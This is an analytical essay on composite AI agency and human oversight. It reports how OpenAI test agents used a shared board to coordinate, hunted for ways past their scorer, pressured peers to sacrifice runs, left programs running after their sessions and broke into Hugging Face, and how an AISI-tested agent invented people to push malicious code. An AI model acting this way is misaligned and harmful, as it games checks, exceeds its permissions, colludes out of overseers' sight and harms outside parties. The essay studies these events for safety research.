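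The agents installed software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

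The agents had soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way around this check. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

### How the group kept a project going

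About ten hours after the first message, a new agent appeared with the same task as the founder of the message board but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent decided to delegate work, so it divided the problem of the scorer into several lines of research and sent out hundreds of assignments.

While it was active, the successor sent roughly 10 percent of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed parts of their work further down. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from the successor, directly or through others. (A sample this small is consistent with anything from about 17 to 48 percent.)

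The agents also developed rules for shared work, with named owners, holds and vetoes. In one case, a file that only its owner was allowed to replace had disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and put a backup in place when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent was less careful, giving its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal before going ahead.

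### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe the scorer at work. But with the message board, it could leave behind a small program to report to the others after it stopped. Several agents tried this on 9 July, and then interest faded. The successor revived the idea, put other agents in charge of it and told them to recruit agents near the end of their budgets. One recruit, with help from about a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

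Other experiments could destroy the software that an agent needed for its own task. Recruiters sometimes pressured volunteers. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent argued that the volunteer had already lost its chance of a good score and that the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer was reluctant but apparently decided to go ahead.

Many volunteers believed they had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen its flag, whatever it did afterwards. But one agent agreed to end its run despite having a very large budget left. By contrast, the agent that had invented the reporting program deleted it shortly before submitting its answer, because it decided the program put its score at too much risk.

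### The turn to Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get data, such as records of other agents' runs, that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and that afternoon another agent was running code there. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, the share taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

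The successor had not made Hugging Face a priority and was not a main coordinator of the attack. Other agents took on that role, and most participants did not need an order. An AI classification of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, which Wijk and colleagues did not check in detail, found these overlapping reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
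| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the test software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with this account. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September 2026 investigation based on public information, found that agents searched the company's internal chat for information about their test and ignored a warning from Hugging Face.

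The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a dataset, and that agent dropped the plan. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one.

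Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. All eleven agents they had identified as leading coordinators of the attack were inactive by then. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What lay in each agent and what lay in the group

Single agents made the main breakthroughs, so most of the hacking skill was in individual agents. The group spread each discovery quickly. After one agent found a way to read the company's files, a second reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others changed what they were doing. It is hard to say whether this was advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, but breaking into a technology company is the kind of task he has in mind.

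The agents planned both individually and as a group. Each agent could break a job into steps and change its approach when a step failed. The group divided the research into parallel projects, and the successor did more of this planning than any other agent. During the attack, several coordinators divided the work, so no single agent had the whole plan.

Strategic awareness was mainly in the individual agents, and it was narrow. They understood that login details and internet access would be useful for whatever the group tried next, and they planned accordingly. Drexler had argued that a large system can tend to acquire resources merely because each part has a local reason to, as a plant grows towards light, and that nobody should mistake such "tropisms" for a will. Some agents went further and explicitly reasoned that general capabilities would help the group. But the agents hardly considered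 the people who could shut them down. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often tried to get past automated security checks but only rarely, and weakly, reasoned about avoiding detection by people, which a group that wanted to keep its power would have thought about a great deal.

The group's clearest contribution was a lasting objective. An agent's own aim, a good score, ended with its run. The aim of finding a general way past the scorer lasted because the founder handed it to its successor in a file and newcomers picked it up from the board. The board therefore served the same purpose as a scaffold's goal file, except that no person had written the goal.

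### How much the group added

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. For example, the group built solvable versions of many of the impossible test programs and obtained information about the scorer from agents that had already stopped. No lone agent, however skilled, could have obtained information from other agents.

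But by 13 July the group had not found the general way past the scorer that it was looking for. The investigators also found it hard to tell how much the coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. For example, the agents' machines sometimes restarted, and some agents tried to predict the next wave of restarts from very few cases. One agent persuaded others to hurry their plans because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The mistaken belief about the scorer also spread through the board and wasted far more effort.

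The attack also has no comparison group. Nobody has given the same ExploitGym tasks and budgets to agents that were actually isolated, whereas Anthropic's search for software flaws did compare cooperating agents with independent ones.

The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents to read most of them. These agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that their summaries may be too charitable about the attacking agents' motives and may exaggerate how well those agents coordinated. The numbers of agents and messages are more reliable than the descriptions of what the attacking agents were thinking.

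### Whether collusion is fragile

Drexler argued in section 20 of his 2019 report that collusion among advanced AI systems would be "fragile and easily disrupted". He was answering the objection that people could never use untrustworthy systems to check one another, because the systems would cooperate to deceive people. He listed five conditions that tend to disrupt collusion, and hardly any of them held on the message board.

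| Condition that disrupts collusion | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A large number must take part | Many took part, but the attack didn't need all of them |
| It fails unless everyone takes part | One agent's refusal made little difference |
| They have different histories and objectives | About 95 percent ran the same model, and nearly all wanted to get past the same scorer |
| Each makes a single decision and can't see most of what the others do | They ran for hours or days and could read one another's messages |
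| They lack common knowledge of their circumstances | The board gave them the same information and the same false belief |

So the case doesn't refute Drexler's claim about diverse systems that each answer one question. The agents' similarity may even have made collusion unusually easy. They often understood messages that seem far too short to make sense without more context, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

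The case fits less well with Drexler's view that developers can readily avoid collusion. He expected them to prefer, for practical reasons, diverse systems without memory of earlier problems. OpenAI had practical reasons to do the opposite, because it was testing particular models and needed many long runs of each. Drexler also assumed that developers could control what information each system received. OpenAI tried to do so, but a shared software store was enough to defeat the attempt.

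His strongest safeguard was a set of diverse critics, any one of which could expose a deception. One agent's veto of the email shows that a single objection could stop a plan even within this group. But that agent belonged to the group and reported to it. A critic that reported to a person could have stopped the whole attack.

### Agents in separate test runs

Agents other than OpenAI's also cooperated without permission. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises, with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

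One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had created, and later agents found and used them. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code.

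This is a much weaker case of composite agency. AISI does not describe a coordinator, a division of labour or agents that sacrificed their own runs. Its account does show that one agent's work can carry over to the next through notes on a public website, and that the problem is not limited to one developer's models. Seemingly impossible tasks may have contributed here too, because some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But other agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also cautions that there were few events and that it isn't clear when the agents understood that their targets were real.

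### One agent or many similar ones

The Hugging Face group passes some of the tests for being a single agent. It compensated when a member went missing, and it kept its aim after the founder stopped leading it. But a thousand similar agents with the same narrow aim might behave in much the same way, because each would fill a gap for its own reasons. The difference should appear when helping the group would lower an agent's own score.

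Suppose that an agent still has a chance *q* of passing its task. An experiment would end its run but raise the chance of passing for each of *n* other agents by *d*. An agent that cares only about its own score will refuse whenever *q* is above zero, since it will have stopped before it can use the result. An agent that serves the group will agree if

*n* × *d* > *q*.

When *q* is 0.05, *n* is 500 and *d* is 0.001, the group gains 0.5 passes on average and gives up 0.05.

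Agents reasoned in both ways. The inventor of the reporting program considered the risk to its own score and withdrew. Others left such programs running even though they noted that they would gain nothing. Volunteers who thought they were already disqualified provide weaker evidence, because their *q* was close to zero, but they still put effort into something that could not benefit them. Wijk and colleagues also saw no sign of agents trying to free-ride on the others' work.

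The attack is easier to explain as the work of many similar agents. Nearly all the agents that joined in the busiest hour did so to learn about the scorer, and only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The research project is harder to explain this way, because it depended on agents that handed on their work and gave up their own runs. For a few days the group was a loosely unified agent. It took its aim from its members, most of whom would probably have dropped that aim once they had a passing score. An experiment could test this by telling some agents that they had already passed and observing whether they stayed to help.

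According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training models to work under a coordinating agent played an important part in making them defer to one another. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that new training will teach models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. That should weaken a coordinator's control over the group, but it would do less to stop agents that read about a useful discovery on a message board and decide for themselves to use it.

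### Whether rogue groups grow more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of this kind will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. Ambitious goals need more resources, so agents with them are more likely to get stuck and look for help. Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. When developers shut such groups down, the ones with the most persistent goals are the most likely to survive. He accepts that the Hugging Face case is mixed evidence for this argument.

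The agents did look for help after getting stuck, but they got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and badly designed tasks can stop even an agent with a very modest goal. From the first evening until most of them stopped, their goal remained to get past the scorer. They became willing to do more to achieve it, from asking for a hint to breaking into a company, and that was dangerous even without a larger goal.

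As evidence for survival, Anderson points out that agents set up a message board again after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one. The wipe happened on 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the software store after a security problem. But the founder of the main July board did not know about another board that agents had started five hours earlier. The founder's behaviour looks more like the same kind of agent finding the same solution again than like a persistent group surviving. That fits Critch's idea of a process that reaches the same result whichever agents carry it out.

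Training could still produce the effect Anderson fears. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May 2026, and Anderson notes that at least some of OpenAI's models interacted with the group while being trained. If those runs earned high rewards, the training may have strengthened the habit of looking for other agents. Wijk and colleagues could not examine this because their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

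## Whether markets push separate services into autonomous agents

OpenAI did not intend its agents to combine during the test, but companies often combine models on purpose because customers pay for finished work. If customers pay much more for a system that completes a job than for services that each do part of it, Drexler's services may not stay separate, however safe they are.

### Results instead of advice

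The best-known argument that separate services will merge into autonomous agents is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. It responds to a distinction that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew in 2011. A tool calculates which action would score best and shows it to a person, while an agent also takes the action. Google Maps is a tool because it ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could be extremely useful as a tool and far safer than as an agent.

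Gwern doubts that customers will settle for tools, since a driver wants to arrive and directions are only a means to that. Relying on a person to act on the advice also slows everything down. If human oversight takes up half the time of each decision in a trading firm, even an infinitely fast program could only double the firm's trading speed, by the same formula that applied to the hackers' operators.

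A person working with a program may eventually add nothing to its performance. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing, and people picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people contributed mainly by preparing openings. Chess is a favourable example for Gwern's argument, though, because the rules never change and a program can play unlimited practice games, whereas nobody can replay a corporate merger to see whether the other decision was better.

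### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and actions learns better than one that takes what it is given. AlphaGo reached professional level by studying human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a glue fails. If someone else picks the test temperatures at random, the program needs roughly 100 tests to find the answer to within a degree. If it picks them itself, it can test 50 degrees, then 25 or 75, and halve the range each time. Seven tests are then enough, because 2⁷ is 128. In some simple problems like this one, letting the program choose its tests reduces the number it needs from proportional to 1/ε to proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

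This is a large gain, but the glue program is hardly the kind of agent Carlsmith fears. It stops when it has the answer, and gaining power would not help it. Most of Gwern's examples are similar. Some are networks that choose which part of an image to examine or which training examples to study next, and even AlphaGo only chose moves on a board. These examples show that choosing improves learning, but this kind of choosing doesn't require a lasting objective or freedom to act in the wider world.

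Training language models on long tasks is stronger evidence for Gwern's argument, since it made them better at planning and acting in general. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for the extinction-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that developers can't keep their models tool-like just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness tends to make models more driven.

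### Speed and strategy

Drexler agrees that customers want results. In section 12 of his report, he argued that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and for how little time, money and effort that takes. He expected services to meet those needs, so he saw no compelling reason to build a general agent that modifies itself.

Carlsmith points out that many of these arguments concern agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals, while his own argument is about planners in general. Drexler's services include stable agents with bounded tasks, so Carlsmith and Drexler could both expect a company to buy an agent that runs its warehouse. They disagree more about who will make the large decisions.

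Section 27 of Drexler's report deals with those decisions. He accepts that competition will push people to hand over tactical choices where seconds count, as in missile defence and trading. In strategy, quality matters more than speed. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very fast responses. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose one quickly when time is short. Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, because the risks of handing over decisions grow and the benefits shrink as the decisions become higher-level.

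His point about speed depends on how long the rest of the work takes. If a board spends a week choosing a plan that takes a year to carry out, deliberation takes up about 2 percent of the total time. If AI cuts the year to two weeks, the same deliberation takes up a third. Choosing quickly from a menu of plans would remove the delay, but whatever wrote the menu would then make much of the decision.

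The point about authority is stronger, because executives have an interest in keeping their jobs. But Drexler acknowledges that more powerful people may remove a decision-maker they no longer trust, and Ngo expected shareholders to do roughly the same to chief executives who could not improve on an AI system's advice.

### Two kinds of merging

Developers can put many skills into one model, or they can put many components under one controller. Either can happen without the other.

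| | No common controller | One controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialized models** | A translation app and a scan reader, sold separately | Carlsmith's automated chief executive |
| **One general model** | A chatbot that answers unrelated questions | A programming agent that directs copies of itself |

Carlsmith gives reasons for building specialized systems and reasons for building general ones. Developers can tune a specialist more heavily for its job, just as the best flashlight is better than the one in an iPhone. A system skilled in cancer research but not in hacking or persuasion would also be less dangerous, and about as useful against cancer. But general systems can be more convenient, as an iPhone is because it combines many tools in one device. A factory with general-purpose robots doesn't have to replace them whenever it changes its product. For some jobs, such as designing a good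 railway system, there may be too little data to train a specialist directly, so developers would have to start with a general model.

Specialists are also harder to coordinate. Someone with separate assistants for email, scheduling, travel and research has to carry information between them. A single assistant with all four skills would solve this, but so would a program that passes the information along. Carlsmith notes that specialists with good enough coordination can act as a general agent.

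The automated chief executive, with its four components and one simple rule, shows that a common controller is enough to restore the capability bundle. A general model that answers one question at a time may have more skills than all four together, but it has no lasting objective and nothing carries out its plans. Markets could therefore favour small, specialized models and still produce the agents that worry Carlsmith. Whether markets favour putting models under common control matters more than whether they favour specialized ones.

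### Specialists under a general controller

General models have replaced many specialized ones since Drexler wrote, but there is a serious economic case for returning to specialized models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by researchers at NVIDIA, argues that most of an agent's calls to a model are narrow and repetitive. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The paper suggests recording a large model's calls in an agent, grouping them by recurring task, and training a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples of each task.

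The paper acknowledges that new agents still use general models, and attributes this to heavy investment in data centres for large models, tests that reward generality, and a lack of publicity for small models. It also notes that computers running a specialist model may stand idle more often, which could cancel the saving. NVIDIA sells the hardware and software that run both large and small models, so it benefits if cheaper agents lead people to use more AI.

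Even in this proposal, a large model can keep what the paper calls "root agency" and assign work to small ones. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends using small models by default and large ones for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement. Both papers spread skills across several models without dividing control among them.

Anthropic's Research tool, which it described in June 2025, has one controller but uses general models throughout. A lead agent plans the research, saves the plan to memory, and starts several other agents that search at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's finding that Claude Opus 4 leading agents that ran the cheaper Sonnet 4 did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on its internal test. The system could, for example, find the board members of every information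 technology company in the S&P 500, which a single agent searching step by step could not do.

A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the research system used about 15 times as many. The research system therefore used 15/4 = 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent for 1.9 times the score, or about half the score per token. This is worthwhile only when a better answer is worth much more than the tokens. Anthropic acknowledges this, although it sells tokens and chose the test. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes the company as adding that most coding offered fewer chances to work in parallel, and that agents were not yet good at delegating. Kim and colleagues found a similar dependence on the task in their experiments.

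Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that this cost would hold back cheap consumer products but not valuable work such as programming. It expected models to learn in training when to start copies of themselves and how to divide the work, replacing the fixed roles that engineers wrote into prompts at the time. OpenAI's training of models to work under a coordinating agent fits this forecast.

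### A company that changed its mind

Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, published an essay in June 2025 called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". It recommended a single agent that does everything in order. Antonelli (2025), in *Context Engineering*, summarizes the essay's two principles: agents should share the full record of their work, and every action contains decisions that may conflict with another agent's. If one agent draws the background for a computer game and another draws the bird that flies across it, the two may choose different styles. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone.

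Cognition argued against dividing work among a team because doing so scattered decisions too widely. It proposed bringing the decisions together, so its argument doesn't support the hope that agency will stay divided.

Ten months later, Cognition wrote that a narrower kind of agent team now worked, in which several agents contribute ideas but code changes still go through one thread. Devin can break a large job into parts and give them to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine. It can also schedule its own recurring sessions and keep notes between them. ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* describes week-long jobs, though delegation remained difficult. Latent Space reports that Devin's share of changes to Cognition's own code rose from 16 to 80 percent.

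Cognition has an interest here, since it advised against teams of agents when it sold a single agent and in favor of some teams once it sold those. The share of changes is also a poor measure of their value. The design is more informative than the figures, and it shows specialization returning under a general controller. Cognition trained a small bug-finding model that it says matches Claude Opus 4.6 on its internal tests and runs about ten times faster. Buteau's *Lessons from Walden Yan* describes another of its systems, in which a leading model monitors a cheaper one that does most of the work.

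Other products had much less agency. After talking to many founders, the developer dhorthy concluded in *12-factor Agents* (April 2025) that most "AI agents" in use were ordinary software that called a language model at a few important points. That was close to Drexler's picture, but models were much less reliable then.

### Finished work

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether agents can deliver results. It gives them real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2.

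This supports Gwern's argument, because a client who can buy the finished project has less use for advice on how to do it. But the agent still fell short on almost six projects in ten, so somebody has to check its work. The projects also end on delivery, like the services Drexler describes. The index measures what agents can do rather than what clients buy, and the latest figure comes from the company that sells the model.

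Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a much larger job, in which one engineer supervised Claude while it translated Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. A person reading 500 lines an hour, day and night, could have checked only about a quarter of that, so supervision on this scale must rely mostly on tests and samples. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this is partly a vendor's success story too, and a translation is unusually easy to test because the new program's behavior can be compared with the old one's.

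In the Bun project, people dropped out of nearly all the intermediate steps, as Gwern expected, but a person still chose the project and decided when it was finished, as Drexler expected.

### The price of a coordinator

In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck complains that engineers often have to coordinate teams of coding agents themselves. He would rather describe the result he wants and be told whether it is feasible and what it would cost.

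Suppose a shop uses five AI services to add one product to its website every week. They study demand, collect supplier quotes, draft the order, write the web page and set up the advertising. Each costs $4. A manager who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each service, giving it instructions and checking its work. An agent could coordinate the services for $10 of computing, and the manager would then spend 15 minutes in total.

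| | Manager coordinates | Agent coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Five services | $20 | $20 |
| Computing for coordination | $0 | $10 |
| Manager's time | $50 | $10 |
| **Total** | **$70** | **$40** |

The agent saves $30 a week, whether the five services are specialized models or copies of one general model. If small models cut the price of the services by 90 percent, the weekly total falls to $52 for the first arrangement and $22 with the agent. The saving is still $30, but the manager's time rises from 71 to 96 percent of the cost of the first arrangement, so cheap specialists make human coordination stand out more as the main expense.

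Mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose a serious mistake gets through 1 percent of the time when the manager coordinates and 4 percent of the time when the agent does. If the mistake costs *L*, the agent is the better choice only when

0.03 × *L* < $30,

that is, when *L* is below $1,000. The shop would let the agent write the web page, but it would keep the manager on an order for $20,000 worth of lamps that might have the wrong plug. If the agent's error rate fell to 1.5 percent, the limit would rise to $6,000.

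The example also suggests a limit to the pressure. Once the agent handles each week's job, the shop could tell it to keep profits growing indefinitely, but that would save only the last $10 of the manager's time, and the agent could make much larger mistakes. This illustrates Drexler's argument about growing risks and shrinking benefits. The argument is less convincing for a company whose agent chooses better products than its managers do, because the company would gain sales as well as time.

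### What would slow the merger

Liability matters because companies compare the saving with the losses they expect to pay themselves. If customers and suppliers bear nine-tenths of the cost of a mistake, the shop will hand over jobs in which a mistake could do up to $10,000 of damage, ten times the earlier limit. A law that makes the shop pay in full brings the limit back to $1,000.

Regulation could require a person to review each step. In the example, 45 extra minutes of review would cost $30 and remove the whole saving, so the shop would have no financial reason to switch. But a competitor in a country without the rule would still save $30.

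Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents. One such fear is that many systems will fail together. If a thousand shops use the same agent and it makes the same $1,000 mistake in each, an insurer faces a $1 million bill all at once. But past disasters have not always changed an industry's direction. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour, but trading firms kept using automated systems.

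### Data that would settle the matter

A company with many similar projects could assign them at random to human or agent coordinators, give both the same models, and record the full cost, including repairs months later, which vendors' figures usually leave out. If agents saved money only on cheap, easily checked projects, the pressure to merge separate services into agents would be weaker than Gwern thinks.

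Providers of AI models could report how many calls come from programs rather than people, and how many of those calls serve a single goal. These figures would directly measure how much separate services are merging under a common controller, which counts of general and specialized models don't.

The most useful records would show how long an agent keeps an objective, how much the agent may spend, and whether a person has to renew the objective. If most agents still worked on bounded jobs after several years of high reliability, that would support Drexler's view. Gwern would have the better case if companies gave agents standing goals such as profit and let them choose the projects, and if competitors that kept people in charge of strategy lost customers as a result.

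## Whether people in the process restrain it

People in charge of a company's AI agents may still do little to restrain them. Carlsmith thought that giving people some of the sub-tasks, including oversight, could be a useful check on a group of AI systems if their work meaningfully constrains the group as a whole. One test is to imagine replacing the person with a program that always answers "yes". If the system would still do the same things, the person was not restraining it.

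Take the shop whose agent wants to order $20,000 worth of lamps that might have the wrong plug. The manager's approval protects the shop only if she has four things:

- Independent information: if she sees only the agent's summary, which describes the plug as correct, she can't discover the mistake. She needs the supplier's data sheet or a sample lamp.
- Time: she must be able to read the data sheet before the order goes out.
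- Competence: she must know which plug her customers need.
- Authority to stop: her refusal must cancel the order, and she must be able to refuse without risking her job.

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents try to find another way to do a task after someone denies them permission. For example, the manager may refuse the order and then find that the agent has bought the same lamps from another supplier.

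### What one reviewer can check

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day. If the system makes 1,000 decisions a day, that is 4.8 percent of them. Checking them all would take 21 reviewers, and one person working alone would have 29 seconds for each.

Reviewers can catch many more dangerous decisions if they check only the most suspicious ones. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 decisions are dangerous, and that the reviewer recognizes a dangerous one 20 percent of the time in 29 seconds and 90 percent of the time in ten minutes. A reviewer who spends 29 seconds on every decision catches 2. If a program instead picks out the 48 most suspicious decisions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviewer catches about 7. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who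 gets tired. In the model, a program that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. The drawback is that the reviewer sees only what the program selects, so nobody looks at the dangerous decisions it misses.

More ambitiously, Drexler proposes taking people out of the fast part of the process and letting them control it from outside. Section 24 of his report distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. A participant carries out a step, so the rest of the process may have to wait for them. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring means watching for danger so as to intervene. People can guide and monitor without delaying any step.

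Suppose an automated laboratory tests 10,000 neural network designs overnight. In the morning, researchers decide which results to pursue, and a safety team checks where the computing power and data went. Removing these people would not make the laboratory faster, so competition gives it no reason to remove them. The number of decisions they make depends on the number of projects, however many steps each project takes. Drexler also expects AI systems to help with the monitoring by examining plans and warning of problems.

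Drexler makes this argument only for basic AI research, where the results need not affect the outside world directly. He says that applications raise different concerns and leaves them aside. The difference matters because a monitor can act only after noticing something. The harm done by then is roughly

harm per hour × hours needed to notice and stop it.

A bad list of bombing targets can do harm overnight, while a bad network design does none as long as it stays on a disk. Research can also reach the outside world by accident, as it did when agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face.

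### How people answer requests for approval

Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying close attention. The 93 percent figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since a careful user would accept just as many if only the other 7 percent were bad. Judging how well users restrain the system requires knowing what share of the bad requests they refuse.

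Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action themselves, and a second group had a model decide for them. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

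The group with rules let through 148 of 245 unrequested actions, or 60 percent. They had chosen "ask" for most of their rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 when the agent asked. The group that judged every action let through about 40 percent, and the model let through about 46 percent. The participants' own money and files were not at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual, but 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much.

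Approval requests can also leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

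Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent, much as Drexler recommends for research.

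That is plausible for software, which is easy to test. But many interruptions have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of cases), and in another 17 percent they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. People were also less involved in harder work. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87 percent of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent in the most complex.

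Anthropic argues that laws should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells agents that such a law would slow down. Yan found that approving each action blocked more than either alternative did, which is a reason for some caution about Anthropic's claim. But *Let the Agent Do It?* found that practitioners became less careful over time and sometimes skipped review when they were short of time, so the advantage may not last through hundreds of requests. A tool that learns from past approvals could then treat approvals given out of tiredness as signs of trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down.

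### Reviewers who lose their skill

People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They also agree more readily if they see the machine's answer before forming their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them. It draws on an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice, and so is less prepared to take control when that is most needed.

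Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying work. These are sensible precautions, although some of the evidence for lasting damage is preliminary. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before seeing the machine's output. This should help against the second bias, but it takes some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

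Adding a person does not always improve a decision, even when the person is skilled. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI system and to hurt when the system was better. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that people will supervise systems more capable than themselves. However, the experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the system on average could still prevent a disaster by noticing a kind of mistake that the system never notices.

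### From every prescription to a weekly sample

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. The physician's role then changes from participating to monitoring, with a review of each decision after it is made until the 500th patient and a weekly sample after that.

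The early stage can rule out only fairly common mistakes. Even if the physician found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent. Sampling can find rarer mistakes, but slowly. If 2 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week, the chance that a week's sample contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

The chance that the sample reveals a problem rises to about 98 percent over ten weeks. The sample therefore protects future patients if someone can suspend the system once a problem appears, but it does little for the patient who has already received the wrong cream.

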